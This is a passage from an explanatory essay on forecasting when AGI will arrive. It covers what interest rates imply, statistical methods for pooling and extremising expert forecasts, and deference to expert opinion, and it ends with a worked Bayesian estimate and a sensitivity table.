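AI can also push interest rates up even if nobody expects AGI. Technology companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres, and lenders charge higher rates when many borrowers compete for their money. Kiplinger's *AI Boom Pushes Bond Yields Higher*, published in October 2026, attributes the rise in yields to this borrowing, and Robertson's August article attributes it to bond sales by AI companies and governments.

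Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, thinks government deficits, rather than AI spending, are holding up long-term Treasury yields. When AI shares fell sharply in early November, these yields hardly moved. He argues that they should have fallen if AI spending had been holding them up, because investors were suddenly worried that regulation would slow data centre construction. But this evidence covers only one week, and companies may not have changed their borrowing plans that quickly.

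Neither explanation of the rise is much evidence about AGI, because companies can expect to profit from data centres without it, and governments run deficits for other reasons.

### Could traders profit from correcting the market?

People usually trust a market price because anyone who knows better can make money by correcting it. A trader who is sure that AGI will raise interest rates can sell long-term bonds short. If rates rose by three percentage points, a fund of long-dated inflation-linked bonds could lose about half its value. Chow and colleagues estimated that investors could gain about $1 trillion by betting against US government bonds if the market was wrong by that much. They doubted that professionals would pass up so much money.

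The trader doesn't have to wait for AGI, because she makes money as soon as other investors change their minds, but she has to guess when that will happen. If she expects AGI in 2035 and nobody else takes it seriously until 2033, she may spend seven years paying the interest on the bonds she borrowed while her clients ask for their money back. One reader of the post noted that the trading firm Jane Street doesn't make bets on interest rates that take years to pay off.

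She may also have little use for the profit. If AGI kills everyone soon after other investors see it coming, she has only a short time to spend it, and if AGI makes everyone rich, she no longer needs it. If AI went from harmless to overwhelming within days, the market might never correct itself. Someone who expects extinction could instead borrow now and spend the money, and would benefit even if the market never corrected itself. But ordinary people can't borrow at the government's interest rate, and banks won't lend them unlimited amounts.

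The studies of model releases also raise a more basic problem, which is that a trader may not know which way to bet. If she had correctly predicted faster AI progress between 2022 and 2025 and bet that yields would rise, she would, on average, have lost money around the main releases but done well over the whole period. When the real rate rose from 1.6% to 2.75%, a bond that loses about 20% for each percentage point rise would have lost roughly a fifth of its value. But her profit from betting against it wouldn't show she was right about AGI, because inflation, deficits or data centres could have caused the rise.

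Another reader of the 2023 post thought that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, in which case prices couldn't reflect one. This is harder to believe in 2026. In February, an essay imagining mass unemployment caused by AI spread so widely that some people blamed it for a fall in share prices. Traders evidently read about AI's future, but if such an essay can move the market, prices had not fully accounted for its argument beforehand.

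Markets may also wait for firmer evidence. Readers of the post argued about whether shares reacted too slowly to Covid-19 in 2020. Some had been stocking up on supplies two weeks before prices began to fall around February 20. But another reader found that February 21 was the first day that at least three countries outside China each reported ten or more new cases. Investors may similarly be waiting for AI to show up in the growth figures before they sell their bonds, and those figures could come late.

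Ordinary interest rates should lower someone's estimate of the chance of explosive growth or extinction within twenty years, but how far depends on how well investors can foresee such events and profit from doing so. Suppose someone starts at 50%, and there is a 90% chance of seeing ordinary rates if neither event is coming. If investors nearly always foresaw such events, the chance of seeing ordinary rates when one was coming might be only 10%, and the estimate should fall to 10%. If investors often can't tell, or can't profit from knowing, that chance might be 60%, and the estimate should fall only to 40%. Today's evidence favours a figure closer to 40%, because economists don't yet agree on whether good news about AI should make yields rise or fall.

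## How to combine conflicting forecasts into one estimate

Well-informed people will probably give different probabilities when asked about AGI. A reader who wants to act on their forecasts needs one estimate, or at least a range. Statisticians have several ways of pooling forecasts, and which one is suitable depends on why the forecasters disagree.

### Averages, odds and medians

Suppose one expert gives AGI within ten years a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. The simplest method is to average the probabilities, which gives 30%. The main alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. For n forecasts, this means multiplying all the odds together and taking the nth root:

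$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}\times\cdots\times\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\right)^{1/n}$$

The two experts' odds are 1 to 9 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is the square root of 1/9 × 1, which is 1/3. Odds of 1 to 3 are a probability of 25%.

The methods differ more when a forecast is extreme. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 10% and 1% have an average of 5.5%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the average hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. This sensitivity helps if the person who said 0.1% knows something the other forecaster doesn't, and hurts if they are just overconfident. A single forecast of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other forecasts are.

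Averaging probabilities makes most sense when a reader thinks one of the experts has the right model but can't tell which. *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends averaging in cases like this. If two experts are equally likely to have the right model, the reader should give each forecast half the weight, which produces the plain average.

Defenders of the geometric mean point out that it gives the same estimate whether forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose the experts at 10% and 50% learn of a result that is three times as likely if AGI is coming within ten years as if it isn't. They should move to 25% and 75%, and pooling their new odds gives 50%. Pooling their old odds and then updating also gives 50%. Averaging the probabilities gives 50% if the experts update first, but 56% if their old forecasts are averaged to 30% and then updated.

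Those who prefer averaging can reasonably reply that the result should also change how much the reader trusts each expert. Suppose the result had a 60% chance of happening if AGI is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The expert at 50% would then have given the result a 40% chance, and the expert at 10% would have given it 24%. After it happens, the first expert should get about 62% of the weight, and the combined estimate is 56% whether the reader averages the forecasts before or after updating on the result.

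The median forecast limits the effect of careless or absurd answers because it doesn't depend on how extreme they are. But it can hide a split between forecasters. If 51 people say 5% and 50 people say 60%, the median is 5%, and it jumps to 60% if one person switches from 5% to 60%.

On 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, with recent forecasts given more weight, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, slightly better than the median (0.121) and the average (0.122). All three methods did worse when forecasts were weighted equally, scoring between 0.130 and 0.138, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of formula.

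Pooling forecasters' probabilities of AGI by a fixed year is usually better than pooling the years they predict. If one group expects AGI in 2028 and another in 2050, the average is 2039, which neither group thinks especially likely.

### Weighting people by how they do on test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organiser asks them questions from their own field, often ten or more, to which she knows the answers and they don't. For each question, they give a best guess and a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. Experts score well on calibration if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the answer, and they get a second score for how narrow the ranges are. The organiser multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually drops anyone whose ranges miss too often. An expert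 whose ranges contain only four answers out of ten would get almost no weight, because a well-calibrated person would do that badly about once in 7,000 tries.

Cooke's method works well if people who are good at the test questions are also good at the real one. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions, where experts can practise on similar quantities. The obvious test questions for AGI are about next year's benchmarks or revenue, and so far people who forecast those well have held similar long-run views to other forecasters. The method could improve a pooled forecast for 2027, but its weights for the date of AGI would have less scientific basis than they appeared to.

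### Pushing a pooled forecast further

The best combined estimate sometimes lies outside the range of the individual forecasts. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) imagine drawing a coin at random from a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. If the coin is flipped and lands heads, anyone who saw the flip should think there is a two-thirds chance that it has two heads. If two people give that forecast after seeing the same flip, the combined estimate should also be two thirds. If they saw different flips of the coin, it has landed heads twice, and the combined estimate should be 80%.

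Any average of two forecasts of two thirds is two thirds, so averaging cannot produce the 80% in the coin example. Forecasters therefore sometimes extremise, which means moving the pooled forecast further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. In the coin example, the pooled odds are 2 to 1, and squaring them gives 4 to 1, or 80%.

How far to extremise an average forecast depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be determined from the forecasts alone. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) notes that the average of a close team's forecasts needs little extremising, while the average of forecasts from widely different sources needs a lot. Satopää and colleagues also expect that hard problems call for less extremising. AGI forecasters face a very hard problem and often use the same few measurements, and both are reasons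 to extremise their average less.

The usual method of pushing a pooled forecast away from 50% can also move it in the wrong direction when the event started out unlikely. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, recommend moving it away from the prior, which is the estimate people would have made without their separate evidence. Suppose two people both start at 10% for AGI soon, and each finds a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2. Each arrives at 18%, but someone who knew both pieces of evidence would be at 31%. Squaring the odds of 2 to 9, as if the prior had been 50%, gives 5%, which is below the 10% they started from even though both pieces of evidence favor AGI soon.

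Neyman and Roughgarden also work out how much to extremise when nobody knows how much the experts' evidence overlaps. They find the factor with the best guaranteed performance, assuming that each extra expert adds less than the one before. For a large group it is about 1.7, so the pooled forecast should be 1.7 times as far from the prior as the plain average is. This is a cautious compromise between two cases they describe. Any extremising is harmful when the experts all have the same information, but a great deal is needed when their information is entirely separate.

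Extremising has improved forecasts in practice, though some of the evidence relies on hindsight. Satopää and colleagues found that it improved the pooled forecasts of about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. On 899 Metaculus questions, raising the pooled odds to the power of 1.55 would have improved the Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111, but that power was chosen with hindsight to fit those questions. Metaculus users were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so the same correction might not help today.

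### How pooling changes the survey of AI researchers

The median of 2047 from the 2023 AI Impacts survey depends on choices like these. Adamczewski reanalysed the answers to see which choices mattered.

The pooled forecast hardly changed when Adamczewski replaced the survey team's curves with ones that matched every answer exactly, although some of the team's fits were bad. The team had fitted each person's three answers with a type of curve that has two adjustable numbers, which can't in general pass through three points. One researcher thought there was a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%.

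The pooling method mattered more. Averaging the years would have been useless because a few researchers gave enormous numbers. For the number of years until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was 784,000. The geometric mean of odds was impossible too, because many researchers had answered 0% or 100%. The remaining options were the median and the average of probabilities, which the survey team had used. For this survey, averaging the probabilities gave roughly what the geometric mean of odds would have given if answers had been limited to between 10% and 90%, so it made little difference how confident the most confident researchers were.

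Adamczewski used the median and combined the questions about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His pooled forecast reaches 20% in 2048, 50% in 2073 and 80% in 2103. The published forecast for tasks alone reaches those levels in 2031, 2047 and 2110. His 50% date is 26 years later, though the researchers' answers are the same.

His version isn't clearly the right one. He says his confidence that the median is an improvement is "very low", and he chose it partly because it gives the same result whether one pools years or probabilities. He has a stronger case for merging the two questions, because they ask about nearly the same thing and people tend to quote only the earlier date. Of 20 papers he checked that cited the survey, seven gave at least one of the dates, and six of those gave only the earlier one, for tasks.

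Even the question about tasks was asked in two ways. Researchers who had to name a year gave a median answer of 20 years for a 50% chance. Those who had to give a probability for a fixed period said 30% for 20 years and didn't reach 50% until 40 years. A pooling formula can't remove this difference, because it comes from how the question was asked.

### Adopting the balance of informed opinion

A reader who has a pooled forecast must still decide how far to let it replace their own. Gregory Lewis, who has worked on biological risks, argues for applying the equal weight view to informed opinion as a whole, so that a person gives their own view no more weight than that of anyone else at least as well placed to judge.

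Lewis's best argument is that if you average everyone's forecasts and then move the result towards your own, you count your reasons twice. Someone who has studied AI and concluded that AGI is decades away may feel that he should give his own reasons extra weight, because he can see how good they are. But those reasons already led to his forecast, just as other people's reasons led to theirs, so the average already reflects them.

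Lewis also has a good answer to people who dismiss experts as biased. He asks how they are any better. Showing that AI researchers have a poor forecasting record doesn't help a critic whose own record is no better. People who defer to experts can still dismiss some strange ideas. Lewis gives extrasensory perception a one-in-a-million chance because scientists reject it so widely.

The main difficulty is deciding whose opinion to adopt. Lewis himself gives the example of asking in the early 1940s whether bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones would soon be possible. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He also mentions philosophers of religion, whose belief in God may reflect who enters the field more than the arguments they study. Staff at AI companies could be better informed than other experts, as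 the physicists were, or they could have joined because they already expected AGI soon, much as believers may be drawn to philosophy of religion, or both.

Anyone who defers to experts about when AGI will arrive has to choose between machine learning researchers, superforecasters, economists and company staff, and the choice can change the estimate by decades. If progress depends mostly on computing power and trends, the relevant experts are people who study those trends, but if it depends on an unsolved scientific problem, they may be the researchers working on it. Choosing well therefore requires weighing the technical arguments that people hoped to avoid by deferring.

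### When experts and markets fail in predictable ways

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that a reader should ask how a group came to its view before deciding how much to defer to it. He wouldn't try to outguess the short-term price of a large company's shares, because thousands of able people study those prices, find out quickly whether they were right, and can make a fortune by correcting a mistake. But he did think the Bank of Japan was creating too little money. Its governors earned no bonus for getting this right, and an outsider who spotted the error couldn't fix it or profit from it, so the error could last for years.

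The bank later changed its policy and the economy grew by 2.3%, which Yudkowsky counts in his favour. This is only one case, and growth has many causes. Several Nobel laureates had made the same criticism, so he was choosing between experts more than overruling them. He also admits that he endorsed a theory of obesity he now thinks was badly wrong, and that he lost money to a friend who bet that AI would improve faster on certain measures than Yudkowsky expected.

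AGI forecasts look more like the Bank of Japan's policy than like share prices, because traders can't correct them. A researcher who answers "2060" in a survey loses nothing if the right answer was 2032. Her errors could easily persist, and so could those of an executive who says "2027". A reader can therefore disagree with either of them without claiming superhuman insight.

Knowing that a group could be wrong doesn't tell someone combining forecasts which way it is wrong, or that they would do better. Anyone can also find a reason why a group's incentives are bad. In the chapter *Living in an Inadequate World*, Yudkowsky warns that sloppy people will detect such a failure every time they look, "whether or not it's there". An enthusiast can say that academics are too timid to predict AGI, and a sceptic can say that companies are too greedy to doubt it, but both stories are plausible, so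 neither settles whom to believe.

Yudkowsky also thinks modesty can be an excuse, because a person who always sides with the majority never has to examine an argument or risk being wrong alone. If everyone did that, there would be no informed opinion left to adopt. Lewis accepts that somebody has to do the original work, but thinks they can pursue an unpopular idea while admitting it is probably mistaken.

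### Keeping impressions separate from deferred views

It may help for each person to report two numbers. The first is her impression, meaning the probability she would give based on her own reading of the evidence. The second is the probability she would act on after taking other people's views into account. Lewis recommends this distinction, and people who reject his stronger claims can still use it.

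Averaging forecasts gives some people's views too much weight when others have already adjusted towards them. Suppose three people's initial impressions of the chance of AGI within ten years are 60%, 20% and 10%, which average 30%. If the two lower forecasters hear the 60% and each move halfway towards it before they answer, they report 40% and 35%, and the average rises to 45%. The first person's impression now has two thirds of the weight instead of one third, and nobody who sees only the three reported numbers can tell.

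People find it hard to separate their own impressions from what they believe after listening to others, especially if they talk about AI with the same colleagues every day. Impressions can also mislead the public, because a headline may report a forecaster's impression of 60% when the forecaster would act on 35%. Still, even a rough separation is useful. If a forecaster says "about 60% from my own reading, 35% after listening to others", listeners can pool the first number with other forecasts and plan around the second. Very few surveys ask for both.

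### A worked estimate

Readers could make their own estimate as follows, replacing the illustrative numbers with their own.

He first settles on a precise claim, that by the end of 2036 AI will meet the LEAP panel's definition of AGI, which covers 90% of non-physical work. Then he chooses a prior of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, that leaves out the opinions he is about to count. If he arrived at that figure after reading METR's report, he would be counting the report twice, so he tries to recall what he thought before reading it.

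Next he groups people who rely on the same sources.

- **Broad panels.** LEAP's experts implied about a 20% chance by 2039, so he puts their figure for 2036 at 15%.
- **Forecasters who build on METR's measurements.** The AI Futures Project is the best known. He puts their figure at 80%, allowing for some chance of a deliberate slowdown.
- **Company leaders.** He includes their investors, who have heard much the same claims.

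He leaves out interest rates, because they bear on explosive growth and extinction more than on AGI itself.

Each group then gets one likelihood ratio. If he trusted a group completely and had no other information, he would simply adopt its forecast, and the likelihood ratio would be the group's odds divided by his prior odds. He discounts this by raising it to a power w between 0 and 1:

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=\left(\frac{\text{group's odds}}{\text{prior odds}}\right)^{w}$$

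A w of 0 ignores the group. He gives the panels 0.5. He gives the METR-based forecasters 0.25, because so much depends on whether progress in coding and AI research carries over to other work. The ratios are then about 1.26 for the panels and 2.45 for the METR-based forecasters. Company leaders rarely give a probability for a defined event, so he uses a ratio of 1.3 for them, from the middle of the range that allowed for their motives. The result is:

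$$\frac{1}{9}\times1.26\times2.45\times1.3\approx0.45$$

Odds of 0.45 to 1 are a probability of about 31%. The panels think AGI by 2036 is unlikely, but they raised his estimate a little because he had thought it even less likely.

The estimate depends heavily on the discounts. With a w of 1 for both the panels and the METR-based forecasters, he would have reached 89%. If he had kept 0.25 but counted two METR-based forecasters as separate groups, he would have reached 52%.

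No theory gives the right discounts, so he varies the inputs he is least sure of, first one at a time and then all together.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value | Estimate | Higher value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 10% | 2.5% | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Panels' forecast | 15% | 10% | 26% | 25% | 38% |
| w for METR-based forecasters | 0.25 | 0.1 | 21% | 0.5 | 52% |
| Ratio for company leaders | 1.3 | 1 | 26% | 1.6 | 35% |
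| All four together | | | 8% | | 65% |

The combined estimate depends most on how much weight goes to forecasters who rely on METR's measurements. A reader with limited time would therefore do better to study how far those measurements apply to other kinds of work than whether executives are sincere about their forecasts.

Even a range as wide as 8% to 65% can be useful, because many decisions depend only on whether the chance is above some threshold. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would save $20 million if AGI arrived by 2036. It is worth taking if the chance is above 5%, which is true throughout the range. Someone who would stop saving for retirement only if AGI by 2036 were at least 80% likely should keep saving, because the whole range is below 80%. If the precaution cost $6 million instead, the threshold would be 30%, which falls inside the range, so the person deciding would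 first have to settle some of the doubtful inputs.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends a similar approach to governments. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its exact probability, and the report suggests planning for early AGI in the same way. It also suggests naming in advance the events that would call for a new assessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Our reader could write down a few such events and the date next to his 31%, so that he can't later persuade himself he had expected them all along.
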